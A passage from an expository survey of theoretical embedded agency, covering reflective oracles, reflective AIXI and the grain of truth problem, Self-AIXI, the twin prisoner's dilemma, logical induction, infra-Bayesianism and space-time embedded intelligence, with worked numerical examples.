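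The choice of oracle matters more than the choice of universal machine, because changing the oracle can make an infinite description length finite, which changing the machine never does. Consider a program that never outputs anything. The oracle may fill in the program's output probabilities in any way, so one reflective oracle could make it output the halting sequence and another could make it output the digits of Ω. Wyeth and colleagues use this freedom to show that for any probability measure, there is a reflective oracle that gives it a finite description. No single oracle does this for all measures, because there are more measures than programs. Computable measures have finite descriptions under every reflective oracle, but whether any other measures do is an open question.

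Finally, the predictor and the world must use the same oracle. For the program that asks the oracle about itself and outputs the answer, one reflective oracle may always answer 1 and another may always answer 0. If the world runs this program with the second oracle, a predictor that runs the same text with the first would predict every bit wrongly. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify for separate agents. It is easier to justify for a single predictor, since it can use one oracle both to predict and to model itself. If the world around it is computable, that world is in its hypothesis class whichever oracle it uses.

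## What do agents with reflective oracles do?

The reflective version of AIXI plans over every world that a program with a reflective oracle can generate. Such a program can also compute the agent itself, so a world containing other agents like it has a finite description length, and the agent can learn to predict them. When several such agents play a repeated game whose rules they know, their play approaches an equilibrium. A different kind of agent, which uses a single prior for both its own actions and the rest of the world, may cooperate with a copy of itself where defecting is the rational choice in standard game theory.

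### The grain of truth problem

In a Nash equilibrium, no player could do better by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that players who don't know each other's strategies can learn to play close to a Nash equilibrium in an infinitely repeated game. The result requires that each player choose the best response to its beliefs, and that those beliefs contain a grain of truth about the strategies the others use.

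The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies for which this is possible. The class must contain the best responses to beliefs about it, because otherwise the other players have no grain of truth about those responses. Kalai and Lehrer's repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which every strategy cooperates until a fixed round or until the other player defects, meets this condition. But Leike and colleagues point out that the condition fails if we add "tit for tat", which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last action, because some best responses then fall outside the class.

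Meulemans and colleagues explain why adding the missing best responses doesn't solve the problem. If we add player A's best response, player B has to take it into account, which may change B's best response. We then have to add B's new best response too, which may change A's again.

A class containing only the strategies of one Nash equilibrium also meets the condition, but it isn't useful because it leaves the players nothing to learn. The class of all strategies contains every best response, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give each strategy a positive probability.

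### Why best responses stay in the class

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein's solution from 2016 is the class of all strategies that a program with a given reflective oracle can carry out. This includes every computable strategy. A player in this class can find a best response as follows:

1. Combine the programs for the game and the other players into one program for the world the player faces. If the player is uncertain about this world, use the universal mixture over all such worlds, which also has a program.
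2. Calculate the value of each action to any accuracy by planning a finite number of cycles ahead. Discounting limits how much the later rewards can matter.
3. To choose between actions A and B, with values V(A) and V(B), take a program that outputs A with probability ½ · (V(A) − V(B) + 1) and otherwise outputs B. Ask the oracle whether this program outputs A with a probability above ½. Choose A if the answer is yes and B if it is no.

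If A is worth 0.6 and B is worth 0.5, the program outputs A with probability 0.55, which is above ½, so the oracle must answer yes. If the two actions are worth exactly the same, the probability is ½ and the oracle may give either answer, since either choice is equally good. Exact ties made ordinary AIXI's policy harder to compute than its values, but the reflective agent never has to find out whether there is a tie.

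Leike concludes that the class of worlds includes any computable game played by agents of this kind, so each agent has a grain of truth about others as powerful as itself. If the agent's program takes 5,000 bits and the game takes 100, the hypothesis "I am playing this game against such an agent" takes at most 5,100 bits plus a constant. If the opponent were instead an ordinary AIXI that anyone can consult, the hypothesis would be infinitely long.

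The earlier proof that no program computes AIXI's policy doesn't apply to this agent. That proof used a world that rewards the agent for acting differently from the program. A world can still run the reflective agent's program, but if the agent chooses at random, the world gets a separate random choice, which may differ from the agent's. Randomness is essential here because, although every world has a deterministic best policy, a program with a reflective oracle typically can't compute it.

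### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, the matcher wins if the two coins show the same side and the mismatcher wins if they differ. Suppose they play one round, and each responds to the other's true strategy using the steps above. If the mismatcher shows heads with probability q, then heads is worth q to the matcher and tails is worth 1 − q. The program in step 3 outputs heads with probability ½ · (q − (1 − q) + 1), or q. The matcher therefore shows heads if q is above ½ and tails if it is below.

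If q were above ½, the matcher would always show heads, so the mismatcher would always show tails and q would be 0. If q were below ½, the same reasoning would make it 1. So q must be ½, and the matcher must also show heads half the time. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

Players can also approach this result by learning. Wyeth and colleagues prove that if Bayesian players know the game but not each other's strategies, their play eventually comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium. If they care almost entirely about the current round, each ends up showing heads about half the time. A Bayesian player never gains anything by randomising, but the oracle may answer at random when two actions have the same value, and this makes the play random.

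Dean Foster and Peyton Young had argued against this kind of result in 2001. Suppose we change each reward by a small random amount drawn from a continuous distribution. Then, with probability 1, the two actions never have exactly the same value, so rational players never randomise. Either they fail to learn to predict each other, or one of them fails to exploit a predictable opponent.

Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class doesn't allow changes by arbitrary real numbers, since almost all real numbers are uncomputable. If a program can compute the change, the oracle can adjust the probabilities until the values are equal again. For example, if matching on tails earns a reward of 0.9 instead of 1, the matcher is indifferent when the mismatcher shows heads with probability 0.9/1.9, or about 47%.

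John Nachbar proved a different impossibility result in 1997 and extended it in 2005. In games like matching pennies, no class of strategies can have all of these properties:

- The players learn to predict each other.
- The class still contains a strategy after simple changes, such as swapping the names of the actions.
- For every random strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the random one gives at least some fixed probability.
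- Every player always has a nearly best response in the class.

The reflective class lacks the third property. All the programs that use the oracle can be numbered. Suppose that in round n a strategy queries the oracle for the action program n is more likely to take, then takes the other one. If program n is deterministic, this strategy never takes the same action as program n in round n. Therefore, no deterministic strategy in the class can take only actions that this one might take.

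### When do the players reach an equilibrium?

The result depends on what the players know and how they explore.

| What the players know | How they choose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The game and each other's strategies | Best response | An exact Nash equilibrium exists |
| The game, which is repeated, and all past actions | Best response to their beliefs | Play approaches an approximate Nash equilibrium |
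| Neither the game nor the strategies | Best response to their beliefs | They may never reach an equilibrium |
| Neither the game nor the strategies | Thompson sampling | Each strategy becomes a nearly best response with probability approaching 1 |

In 2016, Leike and colleagues thought the second result followed immediately from Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, as long as every player knew that the others were Bayesian. Wyeth and colleagues supplied the missing proof, using a mixture over strategies built in the same way as the predictor R. They also showed that the players don't need to know that the others are Bayesian.

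The third result follows from the dogmatic priors described earlier. Suppose the matcher repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the mismatcher always shows heads. The matcher wins two thirds of the rounds and the mismatcher one third. Either could win every round by changing strategy if the other didn't. But each gives a high prior probability to a world in which any other action leads to zero reward forever, so neither changes, even though both have a grain of truth about the real game.

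Thompson sampling forces the players to explore. Each player picks a world at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that world were the true one, and then picks again. Leike and colleagues prove that this works in every computable game, even if the players don't know at first that other players exist. The result only covers situations that come up in play, since the players may never learn what would happen after actions they don't take.

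In the later paper, Wyeth and colleagues prove that a program with the oracle can carry out Thompson sampling if it can calculate the prior weights and the weights add up to 1. The usual weights based on description length add up to less than 1, so an attempt to pick a world may never finish. The proof as it stands therefore requires a different prior from AIXI's.

### Self-AIXI

AIXI chooses the best action at every point in every possible future. With two actions and two percepts, planning 20 cycles ahead covers about a trillion histories. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, predicts its later actions instead of choosing them in advance. It has the usual mixture ξ over environments and another mixture, ζ, over the policies it might be following. For each action it could take now, it calculates the reward it expects if it then behaves as ζ predicts, and it takes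 the action with the highest expected reward. It still has to average over many histories, but estimating an average from a sample is usually easier than finding the best action at every point.

Planning one step ahead may be enough in the long run. At first, each action improves a little on what ζ predicts. Once ζ has learned to predict these better actions, the next choice improves on them, which is like planning two steps ahead. This can continue until the agent is in effect planning without limit.

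The process can also get stuck. Suppose an agent can press left for a reward of 0.4, or press right for no immediate reward but a choice in the next cycle between a button worth 1 and a button worth 0. AIXI presses right because it plans to press the better button afterwards. If ζ assigns only a 30% chance to pressing the better button, Self-AIXI values right at 0.3 and presses left. Even if the same choice recurs many times, while the agent keeps pressing left it gets no direct evidence that it would have chosen well after pressing right.

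Catt and colleagues exclude such cases with a condition on the self-model. Roughly, the behaviour it predicts after an unusual action must not be much further from optimal than the behaviour it predicts after the agent's normal actions. Wyeth and colleagues note that nobody has proved that this condition holds for any combination of policies and environments. Meulemans and colleagues report that it fails for Solomonoff mixtures. They avoid the condition by letting the agent plan further ahead as time passes. In the example, planning two steps ahead is enough.

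The convergence proof also requires ζ to give positive probability to the policy that Self-AIXI follows. Catt et al. assumed this without constructing a class for which it is true. Wyeth et al. and Meulemans et al. independently found that reflective oracles provide such a class. With the oracle, programs can calculate both ζ's and ξ's predictions, and the agent can compare its actions by the method in step 3. The resulting policy has a program, so it is in ζ's class. By dominance, ζ's total loss in predicting the agent's own actions is at most the description length of that policy plus a constant.

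Self-AIXI still treats its policy and its world as independent, so it can't learn anything about another agent by observing its own choices.

### One prior for the agent and its world

Meulemans and colleagues combine the two mixtures into one, as joint AIXI does, and call each hypothesis a "universe". Joint AIXI's own policy is probably outside its hypothesis class. Meulemans and colleagues solve this with a wider class and give two ways to build it.

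One way is to use a reflective oracle. The other is the Reflective Universal Inductor, which Meulemans and colleagues introduce and prove to exist. It is a universal predictor whose hypotheses may include programs that use the predictor itself, so an agent in a hypothesized universe can base its choices on the same forecasts as the real agent. If the true universe, including the agent, has positive prior probability, the agent's forecasts of its own actions and of its percepts both converge to the correct probabilities.

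This prior gives more weight to universes in which other agents resemble the agent itself, because extra copies of a program add little to the length of a description. Suppose the agent's program takes 500 bits, the rules of the game take 40, and an instruction to copy the program takes 20. A universe with two copies then takes about 560 bits, while a universe in which the other player has a different 500-bit program takes about 1,040. The universe with two copies therefore has about 2^480, or 3 × 10^144, times as much prior weight as any one universe with such a different player.

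Meulemans and colleagues measure the similarity between an agent and its environment by the number of bits saved by describing them together, which is about 480 in this example. An agent with separate priors for policies and environments has to encode the program twice, so the upper limit on its total log loss is about 480 bits higher. Its actual loss may not be higher, because the limits can be loose. Two agents can even make identical predictions when only one of them has a prior that connects policies and environments.

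### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Suppose an agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, and knows this. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

On the causal view, the agent should defect, because its choice doesn't affect the copy's and defecting earns one point more than cooperating whatever the copy does. On the evidential view, it should cooperate. The copy runs the same program on the same inputs, so cooperating is proof that the copy cooperates too, and the agent can expect 2 points instead of 1.

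The agents of Meulemans and colleagues follow the evidential view. One reason given is that it allows cooperation that the causal view rules out. This won't persuade someone who thinks defecting is the rational choice in this game. Another reason is that AI models that predict sequences of actions and observations estimate the conditional probabilities an evidential agent needs.

An agent that isn't sure whether it faces a copy can still cooperate. Let p be the probability that the other player is a copy, and let q be the probability that a player who isn't a copy cooperates. The expected rewards are

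cooperate: 2p + 2(1 − p)q

defect: 1 + 2(1 − p)q.

The agent should therefore cooperate if p is above ½, whatever q is.

Meulemans and colleagues apply this to a repeated game in which two identical agents care only about the current round and don't know that they are identical. Suppose each initially believes there is a 10% chance that the other is a copy of itself. If it isn't, there is a 5% chance that it defects for as long as its opponent does, and otherwise its actions are as unpredictable as coin flips.

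| Rounds of mutual defection so far | Probability that the other player is a copy | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | Defect |
| 1 | 17% | Defect |
| 2 | 28% | Defect |
| 3 | 40% | Defect |
| 4 | 50.4% | Cooperate |

Both agents switch to cooperation in the fifth round. This raises the probability to 79%, because a player that always defects in response to defection would have defected again. They cooperate from then on. If they had started with a probability of 4%, it could never have risen above about 45%, and they would have defected forever.

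Meulemans and colleagues argue that a prior based on description length favours cooperation, since a universe with two copies of one agent takes roughly half as many bits to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. The argument seems weaker for this game, because a long history of mutual defection also fits two separate programs that always defect, and these are very short. If each takes 10 bits and the instruction to copy takes 20, then two separate defectors take 20 bits, while one defector and a copy take 30, so the agents would keep defecting. The instruction to copy saves bits only when the shared behaviour needs a program longer than the instruction itself.

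A causal agent can also learn to cooperate in this game if its hypotheses include an environment that copies its action. Meulemans and colleagues show that it needs the same starting probability as the evidential agent. The causal agent cooperates because it wrongly believes that its choice makes the other player cooperate, while the evidential agent correctly hypothesizes that the other player is a copy.

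### Beliefs about actions the agent never takes

Once two agents have cooperated for a long time, each is almost certain that both will cooperate again. The payoff an agent expects from defecting then depends on how it assigns the tiny remaining probability. Suppose it assigns 99.9% to both players cooperating. If it assigns the other 0.1% to both defecting, it expects 1 point from defecting and keeps cooperating. If it instead assigns that 0.1% to defecting alone, it expects 3 points and defects.

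Meulemans and colleagues call an outcome a subjective embedded equilibrium if every agent responds as well as possible to its own beliefs and those beliefs match what actually happens. Mutual cooperation between twins can be such an equilibrium, although it is not a Nash equilibrium. They prove that their agents converge to approximate equilibria of this kind in known repeated games, given a grain of truth.

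This guarantee is weak in games where the agents also have to learn the rewards. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in such games any set of deterministic strategies, however bad, is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some choice of beliefs. An agent may believe that every alternative leads to disaster, and so never try one. The theorem shows that the agents learn to predict what happens, but whether they cooperate depends on the prior.

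### Limits of the oracle

All these agents need unlimited computation. Leike and colleagues say that a limit computable oracle can approximate their results arbitrarily closely, but there is no general way to tell how close an approximation is. Wyeth and colleagues say they use computability theory only as a conceptual tool. They add that people reasoning about each other's reasoning have to stop at some point, and that a reflective oracle is one possible model of how this happens.

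The theorems also don't cover self-improvement. The proofs assume that each agent forever follows one fixed rule for turning histories into actions, though the rule allows for learning. An agent with unlimited computation would gain nothing from faster hardware, so the theory can't explain why a real agent would want it.

The agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe can at least consider universes in which a different program starts choosing their actions, for example after damage to their computer. But the version that plans without a limit assumes it will choose the best action at every later step, so its plans ignore such a change. The version that plans only a few steps ahead uses predictions of its own later actions and could take the damage into account.

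Finally, the choice of oracle can determine which equilibrium the players reach. Suppose two players each get 1 point if they press the same button, left or right, and 0 otherwise. If one presses left with probability q, the program in step 3 outputs left with probability q for the other player. There are three consistent solutions: both press left, both press right, or both choose at random and match half the time. The game doesn't favour either button, so if the players coordinate, it is because their shared oracle determines which one they both press.

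Two players with different oracles might expect different equilibria, so that one would press left while the other pressed right. Wyeth and colleagues suggest that a shared oracle may be a reasonable assumption for members of the same culture or for parts of a single mind.

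## Can an agent model itself without an oracle?

A program can learn accurate beliefs about itself without an oracle, but only if we ask for less than the reflective agents achieve. Logical induction is computable but guarantees nothing about any particular day. Infra-Bayesianism uses hypotheses that leave part of the world undescribed. Space-time embedded intelligence defines the agent to have finite length, but a designer has to choose the agent.

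### A market in mathematical statements

Probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Someone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 would also have to be certain about the 87,653rd digit of π. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program without this requirement. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them every day. The statements can be about the output of any program, including the one assigning the probabilities.

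The probabilities are prices in an imaginary market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, and a slow theorem prover gradually settles which shares pay. The traders are programs whose running time on day n is at most some polynomial in n. A trader exploits the market if its possible profit grows without limit while its possible loss stays bounded. A logical inductor is a market that no such trader can exploit.

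Traders can profit without knowing which statements are true. If a statement costs $0.40 and its negation costs $0.45, a trader can buy both for $0.85 and is guaranteed to receive $1. An inductor therefore has to remove every pattern of mispricing that a fast program could find.

The program sets the prices for day n as follows:

1. Take the first n traders on a list of all traders, limit the losses of each to a budget, and combine their orders into one. Traders further down the list get less weight.
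2. Search for prices at which the combined order gains at most 2^−n dollars, whichever statements turn out to be true.

The combined trader's total gain is less than $1, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never exceeds 1. If any single trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, so none can.

The search in step 2 always succeeds. Suppose a rule raises the price of every statement the combined trader wants to buy and lowers the price of every statement it wants to sell, keeping prices between $0 and $1. If the trader's orders vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't make a profit. A reflective oracle is also a fixed point, but it has to answer infinitely many queries at once. Each day's market involves finitely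 many statements and needs only approximate prices, so a program can find them by trying fractions.

### A statement about its own price

For each day n, consider the statement "The price of this statement on day n is below 0.5." If a trader could buy at every price below 0.5 and sell at every other price, it would trade at any price. A continuous trader might instead buy one share at 0.49, sell one at 0.51, and change its order gradually in between, making no trade at 0.5.

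Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the nth statement on day n converges to 0.5 as n grows. The price gets so close to 0.5 that no fast trader can reliably profit from guessing which side it will fall on. If the statements use 0.8 in place of 0.5, the prices converge to 0.8.

These statements describe a contrarian world, whose nth bit is 1 if the nth statement is true. The world is computable, because a program can run the market and look up the price. The world's description is hardly longer than the inductor's. Putnam's argument still applies, so the inductor's forecasts on the day itself never become much better than coin flips. But the theorem prover can later check the old price, and the inductor then becomes nearly certain of the answer.

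The inductor knows its current beliefs only approximately. If it keeps assigning probabilities well above 0.7 to the statements in some easily generated sequence, it learns to be nearly certain that it does so. If the probabilities are very close to 0.7, it may be unsure which side they fall on. It also learns to trust its future beliefs. Roughly, given that it will later assign a statement a probability above 0.95, it now considers the statement at least 95% likely.

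### Why the guarantees hold only in the limit

If we set every price on day 23 to zero, a logical inductor is still a logical inductor, because traders can make only a limited profit from mistakes on finitely many days. The definition therefore can't guarantee anything about the prices on a particular day.

Even a better algorithm would have no computable general deadline for learning the truth. Suppose a program could calculate, for every provable statement and every margin ε, a day after which the price stays above 1 − ε. We could then decide whether any given statement is provable by searching in parallel for a proof and for a price that, for some ε, is at or below 1 − ε after the calculated day. One search would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable statement converges to a value below 1. But no program can decide which statements of arithmetic are provable.

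In the limit, the inductor can match Solomonoff's predictor. We can add symbols for unknown bits to the language, without any axioms about them, and ask the inductor for the probability that they form a particular string. In the limit, this probability is at least a fixed fraction of M's, the same fraction for every string, and for some strings it is larger than M's by any factor we choose. These limiting probabilities are only limit computable, so a program can compute the inductor's beliefs on any given day, but no program can compute the limiting beliefs that dominate M.

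The algorithm is also extremely slow because, like AIXItl, it takes longer than the programs it runs, and it doesn't choose actions. To compare its options, an agent has to consider what would happen if its program produced an output that it won't in fact produce. The inductor's probability for that output converges to zero, and Garrabrant and colleagues have no guarantee that its beliefs about that output's consequences are reasonable. Demski and Garrabrant's example of the agent that is certain it will take the $5 illustrates this difficulty.

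### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

A trader can profit from one pattern without predicting anything else. Vanessa Kosoy's *Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017) applies a similar idea to sequences of observations. Suppose every even-numbered bit of a sequence is 0 and no program can generate the odd-numbered bits. The whole sequence has infinite description length, but the rule "every even-numbered bit is 0" might take only 20 bits to describe.

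The rule corresponds to the set of all probability distributions in which the even-numbered bits are certain to be 0. The set has a short description, even though many of its members do not. One of those members gives probability 1 to the true sequence, so the hypothesis is true.

Kosoy proves that, for any countable list of such sets, a single forecaster can learn every true one. Its forecasts come arbitrarily close to obeying the rule, although in a weaker sense than in Blackwell and Dubins's theorem. M may also learn a rule of this kind. For example, if the odd-numbered bits look like coin flips, a computable hypothesis predicts the sequence as well as possible. But M can fail on similar rules, as Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed for repeated bits. Kosoy's theorem also covers rules that only restrict the odds, as Kusum's do for a predictor with a reflective oracle.

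### Acting on the worst case

Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who writes as Diffractor, extended the idea from forecasts to actions. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis is a set of possible worlds, and the agent values each plan by its lowest expected reward across those worlds. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor and Kosoy (2020) call whatever picks the worst case "Murphy".

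Suppose an agent has two buttons, and button A always gives a reward of 0.6. Button B lets the agent type percepts into a box containing an AIXI, and gives 1 if AIXI's next action is "left" and 0 if it is "right". No program produces the box's responses, so this world has infinite description length. But the hypothesis "button A gives 0.6" is true and very short. It doesn't specify button B's reward, which could be as low as 0, so an agent that maximizes its worst-case reward presses A. An ordinary AIXI might also settle on A, but its usual convergence guarantee doesn't apply because the true world is outside its hypothesis class.

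In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) consider hypotheses that include one recommended action for each situation and no predictions about the other actions.

The guarantee is a limit on regret. Let V be the highest reward per round that the true hypothesis guarantees, which is 0.6 in the example. The regret after T rounds is

T · V − the expected total reward.

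If the regret grows more slowly than T, the average reward eventually reaches at least 0.6 or comes arbitrarily close to it. The agent may still miss a better option. If the boxed AIXI always answered "left", button B would give a reward of 1, but the hypothesis about button A gives the agent no reason to try it. The agent would need another hypothesis in its class, such as "button B gives a reward of 1", to get a stronger guarantee.

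*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a polynomial-time learner for a special case. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations connecting the agent's action to the average outcome, and an adversary controls everything the equations leave open. Over T rounds, the regret grows roughly as √T. A regret of 100 over 10,000 rounds would average 0.01 per round, though the actual bound includes further factors. The learner never has to learn the parts of the hypothesis that the adversary doesn't use. But several small generalisations of this case are NP-hard, so no fast algorithm is known for them. These hypotheses form a far narrower class than AIXI's, and Kosoy and Pathak still regard the grain of truth problem as open, despite the progress with reflective oracles.

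### Worlds that predict the agent

Worst-case reasoning is most useful when the world contains something that can predict the agent. Gelb (2025) illustrates this in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* with two independent yes-or-no questions, each with a 50% chance that the answer is yes. Omega chooses one question, and the agent may bet on the answer, winning $1.10 if right and losing $1 if wrong. A Bayesian agent that treats Omega's choice as unrelated to its own mistakes expects to gain 5 cents.

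But Omega knows both answers and can predict the bets. The agent would be right about both questions only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega can choose a question the agent gets wrong. The expected result is 1/4 · $1.10 − 3/4 · $1, a loss of about 48 cents. An infra-Bayesian agent declines to bet because its hypothesis includes every way Omega might choose. If the game were repeated, a Bayesian with a broad enough class of hypotheses might also learn to decline, because "bets lose three quarters of the time" is a computable hypothesis.

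Diffractor and Kosoy have a device for worlds that depend on the agent's whole policy, which they call the Nirvana trick. The hypothesis contains one world for each policy that a predictor might have predicted. If the agent ever departs from the predicted policy, it receives an unlimited reward. Murphy therefore always picks a world where the prediction is correct. In Newcomb's problem, this gives:

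| Agent's choice | Reward if the prediction was "closed box only" | Reward if the prediction was "both boxes" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed box only | $1,000,000 | Unlimited | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | Unlimited | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent takes only the closed box, and it doesn't have to run a copy of itself to decide this. The description "one world for every policy" is short even if some of the policies have no program. This version of the trick works only for deterministic policies. An agent that chose at random would have some chance of contradicting either prediction, so even its worst-case expected reward would be unlimited.

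Gelb argues that self-models must be incomplete because an agent can't hold a hypothesis more complex than itself. A commenter on the post questioned whether learning requires exact simulation. Suppose an unknown function labels every network either with the size of its largest group of fully connected points or with the size of its largest group of unconnected points. Both are very hard to calculate in general. But a learner can tell which function it is by asking for the label of a network of ten points that are all connected, which is 10 in the first case and 1 in the second. A reply called such cases contrived and said that a class which is feasible to learn rarely contains hypotheses that are infeasible to evaluate.

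### An agent made of bits in the world

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, define the agent as a string of bits that the world itself computes. The designer chooses the first string, π₁, and the world turns it into π₂, π₃ and so on. Nothing distinguishes the agent's own calculations from other changes that the world makes to these bits. The value of a history is

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ · u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)],

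summed over every possible next string πₜ. Here ρ is the probability that the world produces that string, u measures how good the history is, and γₜ is the weight given to step t. The best agent is the π₁ with the highest value among all strings of at most l bits. There is no separate time limit, because the world determines how much computing the agent gets.

Orseau and Ring give, as one example, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules, as in Conway's Game of Life. The agent starts as a small block of cells, and u is 1 as long as a certain pattern in it, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart. A starting block that keeps its heart intact for 100 steps on average, because it detects and avoids these patterns, is a better agent than one that keeps it intact for 10.

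This agent always has a finite description of at most about l bits, so AIXI would give a positive prior probability to an otherwise computable world that contains it. There may be no general method for finding the best string, but it exists, as does the policy table of an AIXI with a fixed lifetime.

The main objection is that the maximisation happens outside the world. Orseau and Ring accept that only the process that writes π₁, such as a team of programmers, exercises "genuine choice", and that the programmers are part of the world. They also say their definition avoids self-reference because it compares the values of all the strings, and the best one may or may not model itself. The definition seems reasonable as a standard for designers, who choose a program before it runs, but it doesn't explain how the program could choose anything.

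The definition also gives little indication of what a good agent would do, because that depends on ρ. Orseau and Ring admit that "we greatly lack insight into ρ". Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the framework has no equation for calculating ρ, since it assumes nothing about how the agent observes the world. Orseau and Ring suggest using a universal mixture adjusted for what we already know. But they note that when the world can read the agent's code, for every agent there is a world that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. So no agent can do as well as all others in every world, even in the long run.

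*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) also treats the environment as a computation that simulates the agent. It measures description length using the environment itself as the universal machine, so there is no separate machine to choose.

Self-reference returns if the agent reasons about its own future versions. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, show that in one model based on formal logic, an agent can wrongly convince itself that it is safe to put off an important task forever. For example, an agent that must press a button once may prove that its successor will press it, and the successor may then reason the same way. A designer who could calculate V would reject such an agent because the button never gets pressed, but its replacement would still need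 a sound way to reason about its successors.
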